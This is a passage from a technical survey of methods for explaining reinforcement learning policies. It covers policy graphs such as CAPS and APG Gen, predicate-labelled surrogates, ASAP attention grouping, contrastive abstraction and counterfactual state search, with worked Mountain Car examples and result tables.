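Their account may simplify the original. Liu and colleagues mention that the original uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest logical formula that fits a list of cases. Such a formula can contain "or", so an exception might add an alternative instead of deleting a predicate. Liu and colleagues dropped the algorithm because the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of predicates. Ten predicates have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false, and thirty have about a billion.

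### How CAPS builds its graph

McCalmone and colleagues' own method, CAPS (short for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), labels every node of a policy graph. It needs fewer than 500 recorded steps. For each step it stores the state, the action, the next state, the state's value and the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a.$$

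It is 0 when one action is certain and about 1.1 when three actions are equally likely.

An existing algorithm called CLTree then forms the clusters. It scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two kinds apart. The tree's boundaries enclose regions dense with recorded points, which become the clusters. In Mountain Car, the tree might exclude the combination "high on the left slope at top speed", because a car that climbs that high has slowed down. CAPS gives CLTree each state's action and value as well as its features, since states with similar features may require different actions.

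Cutting the tree near its root gives a few large clusters, and cutting it further down gives many small ones. Users can choose the height themselves. Otherwise CAPS picks the height $l$ whose set of clusters $C_l$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l}\bigl(V(c)-\hat V(c)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(c) \;+\; \alpha\,|C_l|.$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the cluster's member states, and $\hat V(c) = \gamma \sum_{c'} P(c \to c')\,V(c')$ estimates that value from the clusters that come next. A large difference between them suggests that the graph's transitions misrepresent the real ones. $H(c)$ is the entropy of the actions within the cluster. It is 0.33 if the policy pushes left in nine of ten states and right in the other, and 0.69 if the states are split evenly between left and right. The last term penalises large graphs, with a weight of $\alpha$.

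The formula for $\hat V(c)$, which is the same in both papers on CAPS, leaves out the immediate reward, so even a perfect graph will show an error wherever rewards are not zero. In the four-item production task, this can change which graph scores better. The values in the correct four-node graph are −3, −2, −1 and 0, but the estimates are −2, −1, 0 and 0, an average squared error of 0.75. The three-node graph with the false loop has an error of 0.33, so it scores better even before the size penalty. With the reward included, the errors are 0 for the correct graph and 0.33 for the other, and the correct graph scores better if $\alpha$ is below a third. McCalmone and colleagues' program may include the reward even though their formula does not.

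The terms also have very different scales. In Mountain Car, an error of 5 in the value adds 25 to a cluster's score, while the entropy of its actions can add at most 1.1.

Like Topin and Veloso, CAPS counts transitions between clusters, but it writes the actions on the edges because a stochastic policy can take several actions from one node. It also outlines in red the 10% of nodes with the lowest average policy entropy and labels them "critical", meaning that the choice of action matters there. For deterministic policies, CAPS uses the gap between the highest and lowest action values instead of entropy.

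Low entropy shows that the policy strongly favours one action, but that action may not be important. A badly trained policy can strongly favour a wrong action. Because the cut-off is a percentage of the nodes, CAPS will mark some nodes as critical even in a task where no single choice matters much.

### One label for ten states

CAPS uses the predicates only after forming the clusters. For Mountain Car, McCalmone and colleagues supplied five predicates for position, from "high up on the left slope" to "high up on the right slope", and five for velocity, such as "moving left slowly" and "moving left quickly". The user has to sort the predicates into sets like these, in which no two can be true at once.

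Suppose a cluster has ten member states, and the policy pushes left in all of them. The car is on the left slope in nine of them, moving slowly in six and quickly in the other three. In the tenth, it is at the bottom and moving left quickly. CAPS keeps a predicate if it holds in more than a fraction $\beta$ of the member states, and the table uses $\beta = 0.3$.

| Predicate | Member states | Holds in all ten | Kept by CAPS |
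|---|---|---|---|
| On the left slope | 9 | No | Yes |
| At the bottom | 1 | No | No |
| Moving left slowly | 6 | No | Yes |
| Moving left quickly | 4 | No | Yes |

The strict rule keeps none of the four labels. It would have kept "on the left slope" if the tenth state had been missing. At best, it could leave only negations, such as "not on the right slope".

CAPS has three predicates to combine. It joins those from the same set with "or", which gives "moving left slowly or moving left quickly". For predicates from different sets it calculates the correlation

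$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}},$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of member states in which each predicate holds and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which both do. If the correlation exceeds a second threshold, $\delta$, CAPS uses "and". Otherwise it uses "or". For "on the left slope" and "moving left slowly", the result is

$$\rho = \frac{0.6 - 0.9 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}} \approx 0.41.$$

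For "on the left slope" and "moving left quickly" it is −0.41. With $\delta = 0.2$, the rule therefore produces "on the left slope *and* moving left slowly" but "on the left slope *or* moving left quickly", even though three of the four fast states are on the left slope.

This will happen whenever two predicates divide a cluster between them, because anything that correlates positively with one must correlate negatively, and equally strongly, with the other. The paper's labels are more sensible because they use "and" between whole sets of alternatives. The program presumably treats each set as a unit or uses a negative $\delta$. Either would give the label "on the left slope and moving left slowly or quickly".

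That is a fair summary of the cluster, but it is false of the tenth state, and a reader who sees only the label cannot know that. The threshold also doesn't guarantee a description, although McCalmone and colleagues believe it does. If a cluster is spread evenly over all five positions, each position predicate holds in 20% of its states, so a $\beta$ of 0.3 removes all five.

In this example, the choice of predicates matters more than the rule for combining them. The car is moving left in all ten states, which is why the simple Mountain Car policy pushes left. If the user had supplied a single "moving left" predicate instead of separate slow and fast ones, even the strict rule would have produced a short, correct and useful label. In CAPS, however, the correlation formula would divide by zero, because the predicate never varies within the cluster and so has a standard deviation of zero.

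### What "or" can hide

McCalmone and colleagues compared some of their labels for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, with those from the strict rule. The strict rule produced nothing for one abstract state. The CAPS label for that state began "Pole is standing up and cart is either moving left or right" and then gave the cart's position as on the left or in the middle. A moving cart always moves left or right, so those words exclude almost nothing. The position excludes only the right-hand side, so the reader learns little more than that the pole is up.

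CAPS did better on another abstract state. The strict rule's label included only that the cart was moving left, while the CAPS label also included that the cart was in the middle and that the pole was either standing up or stabilising to the left.

An uninformative phrase can pass the threshold because CAPS checks it only against the cluster's own states. "Moving left or right" is true of nearly every state, whether or not it belongs to the cluster. A useful label has to be common inside the cluster and rare outside it. If 90% of a cluster's states are on the left slope, that is informative when 20% of the other states are there too, but not when 90% are. This comparison would be easy to add, since the recordings include the other clusters, and it would give readers some of the information that near misses provide.

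Labels work best when the predicates match the quantities that matter in the task. In Blackjack, McCalmone and colleagues described states by the player's total and the dealer's visible card. One node in their graph covers all totals up to 16, and the agent always takes another card there. In most of the other nodes, the agent has a good hand and stops. The graph is almost as easy to use as a printed strategy card because players already think about the game in those terms.

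The Mountain Car graph is also readable. The agent starts at the bottom, where it alternates between pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing. High on the left slope, it stops accelerating and lets the car roll down and up the other side. McCalmone and colleagues call this the optimal strategy, but a car that also pushed right on the way down would reach the flag sooner. A reader can notice this inefficiency only because the nodes have names. In the paper's user study, people also navigated the labelled graph far better than unlabelled ones.

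### What fidelity measures here

In the same fidelity comparison, CAPS mostly matched or beat Topin and Veloso's graphs and generally did at least as well as those of Zahavy and colleagues. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores of Zahavy and colleagues' graphs to clustering on hand-made features. CAPS also had similar fidelity for agents trained with two different algorithms, one producing stochastic policies and the other deterministic ones.

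None of this is evidence about the labels. CAPS forms the clusters and draws the edges without using the predicates, so replacing every label with nonsense would not change fidelity. Liu and colleagues count this independence as an advantage, and in one sense it is, because a poor choice of words cannot damage the graph. But it also means that fidelity, the measure most often used to check such explanations, cannot detect a wrong or empty label. That would take a separate check, such as the share of states in a cluster for which the label is true.

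### Starting from the predicates

Researchers in Barcelona instead start with the predicates and use them to define the nodes. Two states belong to the same node if the same predicates are true in both. The label is then an exact condition for membership, which removes the ambiguity that example states leave. A reader who knows the definitions can assign any new state to a node.

In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao tried this on CartPole with ten predicates from Hayes and Shah. The predicates describe whether the pole is falling, stabilising or standing up, which way the cart is moving, and whether the cart is near the middle or far to one side. The researchers ran each trained agent 2,000 times, each for up to 200 steps, and counted the actions and nodes that followed each node.

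They then used the graph as the policy for a new agent, called a surrogate agent. At each step, the surrogate finds the node for its current state and takes the action the original agent took most often there. If the graph captures what matters about the original agent's behaviour, the surrogate should perform about as well.

At first it did not, and in a large share of runs the pole fell or the cart left the track. Climent and colleagues concluded that the original agents had learned that a pole can lean to one side and still be stable because the cart is moving, which none of the ten predicates could express. They added two predicates for this, one for each side, and tested the result on 105 agents with different amounts of training.

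| How the agent chose its actions | Runs that lasted 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Original network | 78.65% |
| Surrogate from the graph | 78.16% |
| Network or surrogate, at random each step | 72.95% |
| Network or random action, at random each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions only | 0% |

Two policies can be equally successful but use incompatible strategies, in which case switching between them should hurt performance. The third row shows that switching did little harm here.

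It is less clear why the two new predicates helped. Under the paper's definitions, a leaning pole is either falling or stabilising unless the velocity of its tip is exactly zero. The new predicates apply only when that velocity is zero, which should almost never happen in a simulation with continuous velocities. The program may have used rounded values or a tolerance that the definitions omit.

The sentences produced from the first ten predicates could look reasonable to a person, and Climent and colleagues note that human judgement may not be enough to validate explanations in complex systems. Running the surrogate helped because it revealed a missing distinction, though it could only have revealed one that affected success.

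This dependence on the designer is the drawback of starting from predicates. Suppose a designer describes Mountain Car only by position. States C and D, which share a position but differ in velocity, then fall into one node, "at the bottom". The policy pushes left in C and right in D, so the graph would show an agent that chooses at random there, although the policy is deterministic. CAPS would probably keep C and D in separate clusters, because their actions and values differ, but with the same predicates it would label both "at the bottom". A reader who noticed two nodes with the same name leading to different actions might suspect that the vocabulary was missing something. In a graph built from the predicates, the only signs of the lost distinction are mixed actions or a failing surrogate.

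More predicates reduce this risk but make the graph larger. *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together. It uses ten predicates, most with several possible values, and two of them concern the other player. The ten predicates allow more than 37 million combinations, so no recording can cover them all. In a combination that was not recorded, the surrogate acts as it would in the closest recorded one, or at random if none is close.

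The Overcooked surrogates also show that a surrogate can perform well without describing the original agent accurately. In two of five kitchen layouts, surrogates that always took the most common action scored higher than the original agents. They had removed some of the originals' mistakes, which made them less accurate as descriptions. In another layout, the same kind of surrogate barely functioned, while one that reproduced the original's action probabilities did almost as well as the original. Tormos and colleagues conclude that such graphs can approximate an opaque agent if the predicates are expressive enough.

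### Describing a group and explaining it

Even an exact label may not show why the policy treats a group of states alike. Suppose a cluster contains every recorded state in which the car is on the left slope and moving left, and no others. The label "on the left slope and moving left" describes it exactly, but the simple policy responds only to the direction of movement. It would still push left if the car were on the right slope with the same velocity, and it would push right if the car were on the left slope but moving right.

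The label describes the group correctly but gives both facts equal weight. A reader who takes the slope to be the reason will expect the car to push left whenever it is on that slope. That prediction is wrong when the car turns round and starts its run at the flag.

Listing what the members of a group share describes the group, but explaining it requires identifying which of those shared properties affect what the policy does. Recorded behaviour, like example states, is often not enough to identify them. To find out, one has to change one property at a time and see whether the action changes. Neither CAPS nor the Barcelona method does this when it assigns labels.

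Surrogates have the same limitation. A surrogate that balances the pole shows that its predicates contain enough information for the task, but the original network may use something else that happens to vary with them. In CartPole, the average movement of the cart correlated only weakly (0.26) between the original agents and their surrogates despite nearly identical success rates, which is a sign of such a difference. The Pong agents that could win from a fixed list of moves are a more extreme case, since a surrogate that watched the ball might win every point too.

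*CausalXRL* (2026) fits causal graphs to the recorded behaviour of trained agents. It states that these graphs are meant to be faithful to the policy's behaviour in the recordings, not to recover the agent's internal reasoning. Labelled policy graphs are also best read as descriptions of behaviour.

A description is enough for an operator who supervises the agent under familiar conditions. The operator mainly needs to recognise the current node and know what usually follows, so an irrelevant detail in the label does no harm as long as it stays true. A developer who plans to change the environment, or an auditor who wants to know how the agent would behave outside the recorded conditions, needs to know which properties the policy responds to.

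### The work of writing predicates

To use the published CAPS program in a new environment, a programmer has to write a class of predicates and a function that runs the agent and collects the data. For Mountain Car this takes a few lines, because position and velocity are already numbers. McCalmone and colleagues also suggest predicates for self-driving cars, such as "there is a stop sign". If the agent's input is a camera image, checking that predicate requires a separate program that recognises stop signs. Any mistakes in recognition will end up in the labels, and a reader could easily blame them on the agent.

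Simple words can also hide precise boundaries. A number in the code determines whether a car is moving "slowly" or "quickly", and two readers may imagine different numbers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these terms are subjective. They used them because a still picture of the car does not show its velocity, and they propose adding short video clips.

A program could choose the boundaries instead. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) doubt that this would help, because the resulting predicates may need an explanation too. Their example is a pair of predicates for high and low sugar, divided at an arbitrary threshold that a decision tree chose. A doctor would recognize the words but could not tell from them why the boundary lies where it does. The objection is weaker if the policy changes its action at the threshold, because the threshold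 then describes the policy even if it has no medical meaning.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also point out that answers built from predicates concern only the immediate action. The label "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly" helps a reader recognise the situation and look up what the car does next, but it doesn't explain why the car is on that slope.

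## Can the features a policy relies on show why states belong together?

A label such as "on the left slope and moving left" lists what the members of a group share, including things the policy ignores. A better explanation of the group would name only the features the policy responds to. Researchers have looked for these features in the splits that produced a group and in the inputs the policy needs to act as it does. Others explain a group by comparing the agent's behaviour with another action or another policy.

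### Exact conditions

Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, records the features it used to split off each group, and this record defines exactly which states belong to the group. They also treat the record as an explanation of individual states. If one of the recorded features changed, the state would move to another group and the agent would treat it differently, while changes to any other feature would make no difference to the agent.

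The four-item production task shows a gap in this reasoning. With the lower threshold, the node containing 0000 and 0100 has the condition "the agent makes item 4 and lacks item 3". The agent's choice also depends on whether it has item 4, since it makes item 4 in 0000 but item 3 in 0001. The record lists only item 3, which wrongly implies that the agent is indifferent to item 4. Item 4 is missing because APG Gen sorts states by action before it splits on any feature, and that sorting had already separated the states with item 4 from those without it.

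The action is therefore part of the condition, so a reader has to know what the policy does in a new state before applying the condition to it. Topin and Veloso's eight-item example avoids this problem by using only features to describe a node, as the states in which the agent holds items 2 and 3. The published steps would not produce that description, because every state in which the agent makes item 1 already includes both items and has the same value, so APG Gen would have nothing to split. The paper's introduction describes a version that starts with all states in one group, which could record both items. A program could also compare the finished nodes to find features that separate them. For 0000 and 0100, this gives "lacks items 3 and 4".

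In the earlier test with 15 items, APG Gen classified over 93% of features correctly, and Topin and Veloso attribute the errors to the order of the splits. The 93% is hard to judge without knowing how many features matter in a typical state. Labeling every feature unimportant would be right 80% of the time if three of the 15 mattered, and 93% of the time if only one did.

A condition can also be exactly true but uninformative if readers don't know what its features stand for. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted decision trees to agents that play the Atari game MsPacman. A neural network first reduced the screen to 16 numbers, and the trees tested those numbers. One path leads to action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Readers can check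 whether a state meets this condition without learning what is happening in the game. APG Gen's conditions are readable in the production task only because each feature stands for an item.

### Grouping states by the inputs that matter

*ASAP* (attention-based state space abstraction for policy summarization) groups two states together if the policy relies on the same features in both (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023). Bekkemoen also wrote the review, doubting there whether example states are enough, and ASAP is a response to that problem.

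ASAP gives each state an attention map, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. To find out whether a map is right, it replaces part of the state with values from a baseline state, which represents the "absence" of the features. If $s_i$ is the original state, $g_i$ its attention map and $s_{\text{base}}$ the baseline, the masked state is

$$\hat s_i = g_i \odot s_i + (1-g_i)\odot s_{\text{base}},$$

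where $\odot$ means that the multiplication happens separately for each feature. A feature with attention 1 keeps its value, and a feature with attention 0 takes the baseline value.

For Mountain Car, the baseline is the car at rest at position −0.5. State E from the earlier table has position −0.9 and velocity −0.017. Suppose its attention is 0.1 for position and 0.8 for velocity. The masked position is then −0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.54, and the masked velocity is 0.8 × (−0.017) = −0.0136. If the policy still pushes left with about the same probability, the map has preserved the information the policy uses.

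A small neural network produces the groups and the maps together. For each state, it outputs a list $u_i$ of the probabilities of belonging to each group, and a further layer turns these into the attention map. A state that certainly belongs to one group therefore has the same map as every other certain member. Training leaves the policy itself unchanged and minimises

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\lVert \pi(\cdot\mid s_i)-\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s_i)\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\Vert\,u_i)+\lambda_2\lVert g_i\rVert_1\Bigr).$$

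The first term penalises any change in the policy's action probabilities when ASAP masks the state. The last term is the sum of the attention values, which trains the network to ignore features that the policy does not need. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the other two terms relative to the first.

The middle term makes membership more definite. It measures how far $u_i$ is from a sharpened version of itself,

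$$p_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}^2/h_j}{\sum_{j'} u_{ij'}^2/h_{j'}}, \qquad h_j=\sum_i u_{ij}.$$

With two groups of equal size, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. Dividing by the group's total membership $h_j$ helps keep the network from putting everything in one large group.

The explanation shows each group's attention map, a representative state with its action, and a policy graph. In Mountain Car, Bekkemoen and Langseth could say that the policy pushes left in one group because of velocity and disregards position, and that it also pushes left in another group, where velocity matters less. They make both statements without mentioning the state's value, which they consider hard for people to relate to. They also argue that the explanation is not circular, because they did not group the states by action.

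Their richest example is Flappy Bird, in which a bird must flap at the right moments to fly through gaps in pipes. The state has 12 features, nine for the positions of three pipes and three for the bird's height, speed and rotation. In one of the two groups where the agent usually flaps, it relies most on the lower edge of the first pipe's gap, and also on the second pipe. In the other, the bird is climbing towards a higher gap at the second pipe, but the map still shows the first pipe as important. Bekkemoen and Langseth suggest that the agent uses the first pipe to judge where it is relative to the second.

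### How well the groups hold up

Bekkemoen and Langseth tested ASAP on Mountain Car, CartPole, Flappy Bird, Acrobot and Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. They compared its groups of states with groups based on other information, such as the activations in the policy's last hidden layer and three existing measures of feature influence.

The first test was whether the members of a group resemble one another. It used the silhouette score, which compares a state's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

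| Task | ASAP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.226 | 0.191 (state value) |
| CartPole | 0.127 | 0.134 (Shapley values) |
| Acrobot | 0.057 | 0.120 (activations) |
| Flappy Bird | 0.103 | 0.142 (activations) |
| Swimmer | 0.101 | 0.133 (Shapley values) |

ASAP ranked first in one task and second in four, although its loss does not reward similarity between states. But all the scores are close to zero, so the groups overlap a good deal. In Flappy Bird, the two groups where the agent flaps were among the most scattered.

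The next test replaced the policy with the groups, assigning each group the most probable action among its members. Another test kept the policy but masked its inputs with the attention maps. The table shows average returns over 100 episodes; higher is better.

| Task | Original policy | One action per ASAP group | One action per activation group | Policy with ASAP masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −114.4 | −133.1 | −114.4 | −113.1 |
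| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 201.5 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −73.1 | −96.5 | −88.6 | −72.3 |
| Flappy Bird | 479.8 | 457.7 | 2.1 | 492.3 |
| Swimmer | 305.9 | 337.7 | 309.9 | 305.6 |

The Flappy Bird result is impressive because the bird crashed almost at once with every rival grouping. But on Mountain Car and Acrobot, groups based on activations did better than ASAP's. On Mountain Car, they matched the original policy, while ASAP's groups needed about 19 more steps on average and groups based on the raw state never reached the flag. In Swimmer, ASAP's groups scored higher than the policy they were supposed to describe, so they did not reproduce it exactly.

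The comparison also favoured ASAP in one respect, because Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by hand (five for Mountain Car and CartPole, ten for Acrobot and Swimmer, eleven for Flappy Bird). They ran ASAP several times, inspected the results and picked an assignment that balanced their aims. A user with a new task would have to do the same without knowing in advance what a good result looks like.

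Masking with ASAP's maps hardly affected performance in any task. The other three measures of feature influence did about as well on CartPole and Mountain Car, where DeepLIFT slightly outscored ASAP, but all three failed in Flappy Bird. ASAP did better overall partly because it trains its maps for exactly this test, as Bekkemoen and Langseth acknowledge.

Good performance with masked inputs shows that the policy can do without whatever the map removed, but not that it needs everything the map kept. For example, a map with attention 1 on every feature would leave all states unchanged, so performance would not drop. The penalty on attention makes such a map unlikely, but a more direct test of whether the policy needs the features with high attention would mask them and check that the behaviour changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a similar distinction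 for language models, where a sentence can be sufficient to reconstruct a network's internal state and still be false about what that state does.

### Compared with what?

An attention map depends heavily on the baseline. The simple Mountain Car policy from earlier pushes the car in the direction it is moving, or right if it is at rest, regardless of position. The table gives the smallest attention to velocity that preserves the policy's action in each of the five earlier states, first with the car at rest as the baseline and then with the car drifting left at 0.01.

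| State | Velocity | Action | Baseline at rest | Baseline drifting left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | Push right | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.002 | Push right | 0 | 0.83 |
| C | −0.02 | Push left | Just above 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.049 | Push right | 0 | 0.17 |
| E | −0.017 | Push left | Just above 0 | 0 |

With the car at rest as the baseline, no feature seems to matter in A, B and D, because the policy would also push right at the baseline and ASAP can mask everything. Yet the policy pushes right in these states only because the car is not moving left. A slight change in the baseline reverses the result, so that velocity matters in A, B and D but not in C and E.

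Both maps are correct, because each explains why the policy acts differently from how it would act at the baseline. Zero attention means "the same as at the start", and a reader who takes it to mean "for no particular reason" will misunderstand the group. The size of the numbers can also mislead. The policy uses velocity in the same way in A and B, but B needs far more attention under the drifting baseline because its velocity is close to the point where the action changes.

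ASAP needs a policy whose probabilities change smoothly, so it could not reproduce this table exactly, but a policy with a steep change at zero velocity would come close. The example also weakens the claim to have avoided circularity, because with the car at rest as the baseline, the maps put A, B and D in one group and C and E in the other, which is the same as grouping the states by action.

With a different policy, attention can fail to separate actions at all. Suppose the car coasts when it is at rest and otherwise pushes in the direction it is moving. Both C and D then require velocity but not position, so they could have the same map even though the car pushes left in C and right in D. ASAP's loss does not prevent them from being put in one group. In the experiments, each group often corresponded to one action, but only when there were enough groups.

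Qian and Zhao met a version of this problem with Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features according to how much each one adds on average. An earlier method, SILVER, groups states by their Shapley values and assumes that states with similar values call for the same action. Qian and Zhao found this assumption reasonable with two actions but not with many, because a state may then lie near several groups at once. They kept the groups but queried the policy for its action at the borders between them. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a successor method, drops the grouping. It trains a simple model on every state the agent visited and uses the Shapley values only to help explain that model.

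Qian and colleagues also warn that careless masking can create states unlike any the policy has encountered, which makes the results unreliable. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the start state as their baseline partly for this reason, since zero may be an impossible value for a feature, such as a person's height. But combining features from two valid states can still produce an invalid one. In Flappy Bird, for example, a mask could move the first pipe back to its starting distance, leaving it behind the second.

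ReShap keeps the states realistic by averaging the policy's output over states that the agent visits and that share the unmasked features. However, this can give credit to features the policy ignores. If an agent never holds one of items 2 and 3 without the other, knowing whether it holds one reveals whether it holds the other, and the two receive equal credit even if the policy uses only one of them.

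### Reasons that depend on a contrast

A method can compare the agent's action with another it might have taken, instead of using a baseline state. Liu and colleagues add this comparison to the labelled graphs of CAPS. In abstract states that CAPS marks as critical, they force the agent to take a different action and then let the policy take over again. They record how long the episode lasts and estimate the probability of failure with a separate neural network, trained on about 100,000 samples of the agent's behaviour.

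Each node of the graph also shows these two quantities for the agent's normal behaviour. In the Mountain Car graph, for example, an agent that is high on the left slope and moving left slowly stops accelerating, needs about 47 more steps and has a 0% chance of failing. A user can then ask what would happen if the agent took a different action.

In the four-item task, such a comparison gives a good explanation of why the agent doesn't make item 2 in state 0011. The agent makes item 1 and finishes in one action, whereas making item 2 first would use up items 3 and 4 and bring the total to five actions. But in 0111, which belongs to the same node, the agent already holds item 2, so the forced action changes nothing and the agent finishes in two actions. An average of 3.5 actions would describe neither state. A group of states can therefore be uniform under the agent's own policy and still vary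 when the agent departs from it.

Forcing one action may also reveal little when success depends on a long series of actions. In Mountain Car, one push in the wrong direction leaves the velocity only 0.002 away from what the right push would have produced, and the policy can soon make up for it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the failure probabilities in their Blackjack graph are hard to interpret, since a player can make the right decision and still lose by chance.

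*BXRL* (2026) describes a related method, COUNTERPOL, that changes the policy instead of a single action. It searches for the smallest change to the policy that would reach a chosen level of performance, or of some other behaviour. The states where the action probabilities had to change can be grouped together because changing the policy there achieves the target. In the paper's example, a driving agent would collide less often if it slowed down more when the nearest vehicle was close ahead, while its behaviour elsewhere stayed almost the same.

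*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) presents a method that compares several policies, or one policy at several stages of training, and places the borders between groups of states where the behaviour differs most. Each group is a box with explicit limits on the features, such as a range of positions and a range of velocities.

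The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $J_i$ lists the share of policy $i$'s transitions that go from each group to each other group, and the $k$ policies have equal weight, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i\right) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(J_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy from the previous section. The algorithm starts with one group and keeps making the split that increases this quantity most, until the gain no longer exceeds a fixed penalty for each extra group.

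Suppose one Mountain Car policy always pushes right and never leaves the middle of the valley, while a trained policy makes only half of its transitions there. If all states are in one group, the divergence between the policies is 0. Separating the middle from the rest raises it to about 0.22, ignoring the few transitions that cross the border. The border is clearly justified because it separates the part of the valley that both policies use from the parts that only the trained one reaches.

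Bewley and colleagues tested the method on an agent learning to cross a maze with two walls. The algorithm received only the agent's positions during 750 episodes, but two of its first three borders lay exactly along the walls. A major difference between the early and late agents was that the late ones had learned to get past each wall. A second layer of splits divided training into ten periods, and in one of them the agent often got stuck below the upper wall.

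In a simulated moon landing, eight of the eleven splits concerned horizontal position or speed. The researchers attribute this to gravity, which governs most of the vertical movement throughout training. Although the twelve boxes had explicit borders, the researchers still had to write a key describing them in words, such as "low and central".

The method needs two different policies to compare, because with only one, the two terms of the divergence are equal and it makes no splits. A developer who wants to know what changed during training can naturally compare policies from different stages of training, but an auditor with a single finished policy would have to choose another policy to compare it with, and that choice could change the groups.

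### Stories that nobody tests

Knowing which features matter still leaves room for speculation about why they matter. The best evidence comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on such maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

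Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible explanations of the saliency maps by changing the games. In Breakout, the maps often highlight the tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened or strengthened depending on the tunnel's location, so the tunnel alone could not explain the highlight.

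In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, such as freezing it or changing it at random. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed much the same, so the maps gave little indication of how the agent responded to the score. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more when the enemies were close, but the researchers found no such pattern when they took measurements, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

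They tested one kind of agent in two games, so other agents might really aim at tunnels. Their conclusion that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them holds either way. Researchers seem to have been slow to change how they use the maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they still typically inspect maps by eye, for one agent and a few states, and identifies only two studies that had moved towards systematic measurement.

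ASAP is the only one of the three approaches that tests its stated reasons by intervention. It changes the policy's inputs and checks how the policy responds. APG Gen's conditions come from recorded behaviour, and Topin and Veloso tested them against answers computed from the known task. Liu and colleagues intervene on the agent's actions. This tests the effects of an action, not which features led the agent to choose it. Bewley and colleagues use only recordings.

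ASAP tests the attention maps but not the interpretations that people add to them. The idea that the Flappy Bird agent uses the first pipe to judge its position relative to the second is the kind of interpretation that Atrey and colleagues warn about. One could test it by moving only the first pipe in the simulator and checking whether the bird flaps as though the second pipe had moved.

### Finding the edge of a group

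Recent work on counterfactual states applies this kind of test to the borders between groups. A counterfactual state is a state that has been changed so that the policy acts differently. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers semifactual states, which are valid only if the policy acts the same after the change. It treats a change as better if it brings the agent close to acting differently, because such a change makes a stronger argument.

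States A and B in Mountain Car form such a pair. In A, the car is on the right slope, moving right at 0.04, and pushes right. B is a semifactual for A because the car would still push right if its velocity were only 0.002. At −0.001 it would push left, so that state is a counterfactual. Together, the two changed states show that the border is near zero velocity, which typical members could not show, however many were given.

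*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) automates this search. Starting from one state, the program changes one feature by one unit at a time and checks which action the policy chooses. If the action stays the same, the new state joins the region and the program continues from there. If the action changes, the new state marks the region's border. The program reports the whole region and the smallest changes that lead out of it.

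In the four-item task, a search from 0000 would find that the agent also makes item 4 in 0100, 0010 and 0110, and that adding item 4 changes the action. The reason for the group is "lacks item 4", which the policy's actions confirm. Elashkin and Grumberg present the search as a way to explain single decisions, but it could also group all the states. Two such regions can never partly overlap, so running the search from every state would sort the states into groups, each with a tested border. In this task, the result is the three-node graph with the false loop, because the search compares only the current action.

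Elashkin and Grumberg tried the program on Taxi, a small grid task in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. For a trained agent about to pick up the passenger, the region contained only three states, which differed in the destination. That makes sense, since the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is on board. In another state, where the taxi should drive south, a half-trained agent drove north, and its region contained only that state. The fully trained agent drove south, and its region contained 125 states.

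However, a small region can be interpreted in different ways. In Taxi, Elashkin and Grumberg take the small pickup region as a sign that the action requires precision. In a different grid task, they take a two-state region as a sign that the agent's decision to move forward is fragile. Both readings are sensible, but they depend on knowing when an action should be sensitive to small changes.

The regions can also contain states that never occur in practice, so a border may describe behaviour that no operator will see. The exact search takes longer as regions grow, although a shorter version can stop once it finds the smallest changes that alter the action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

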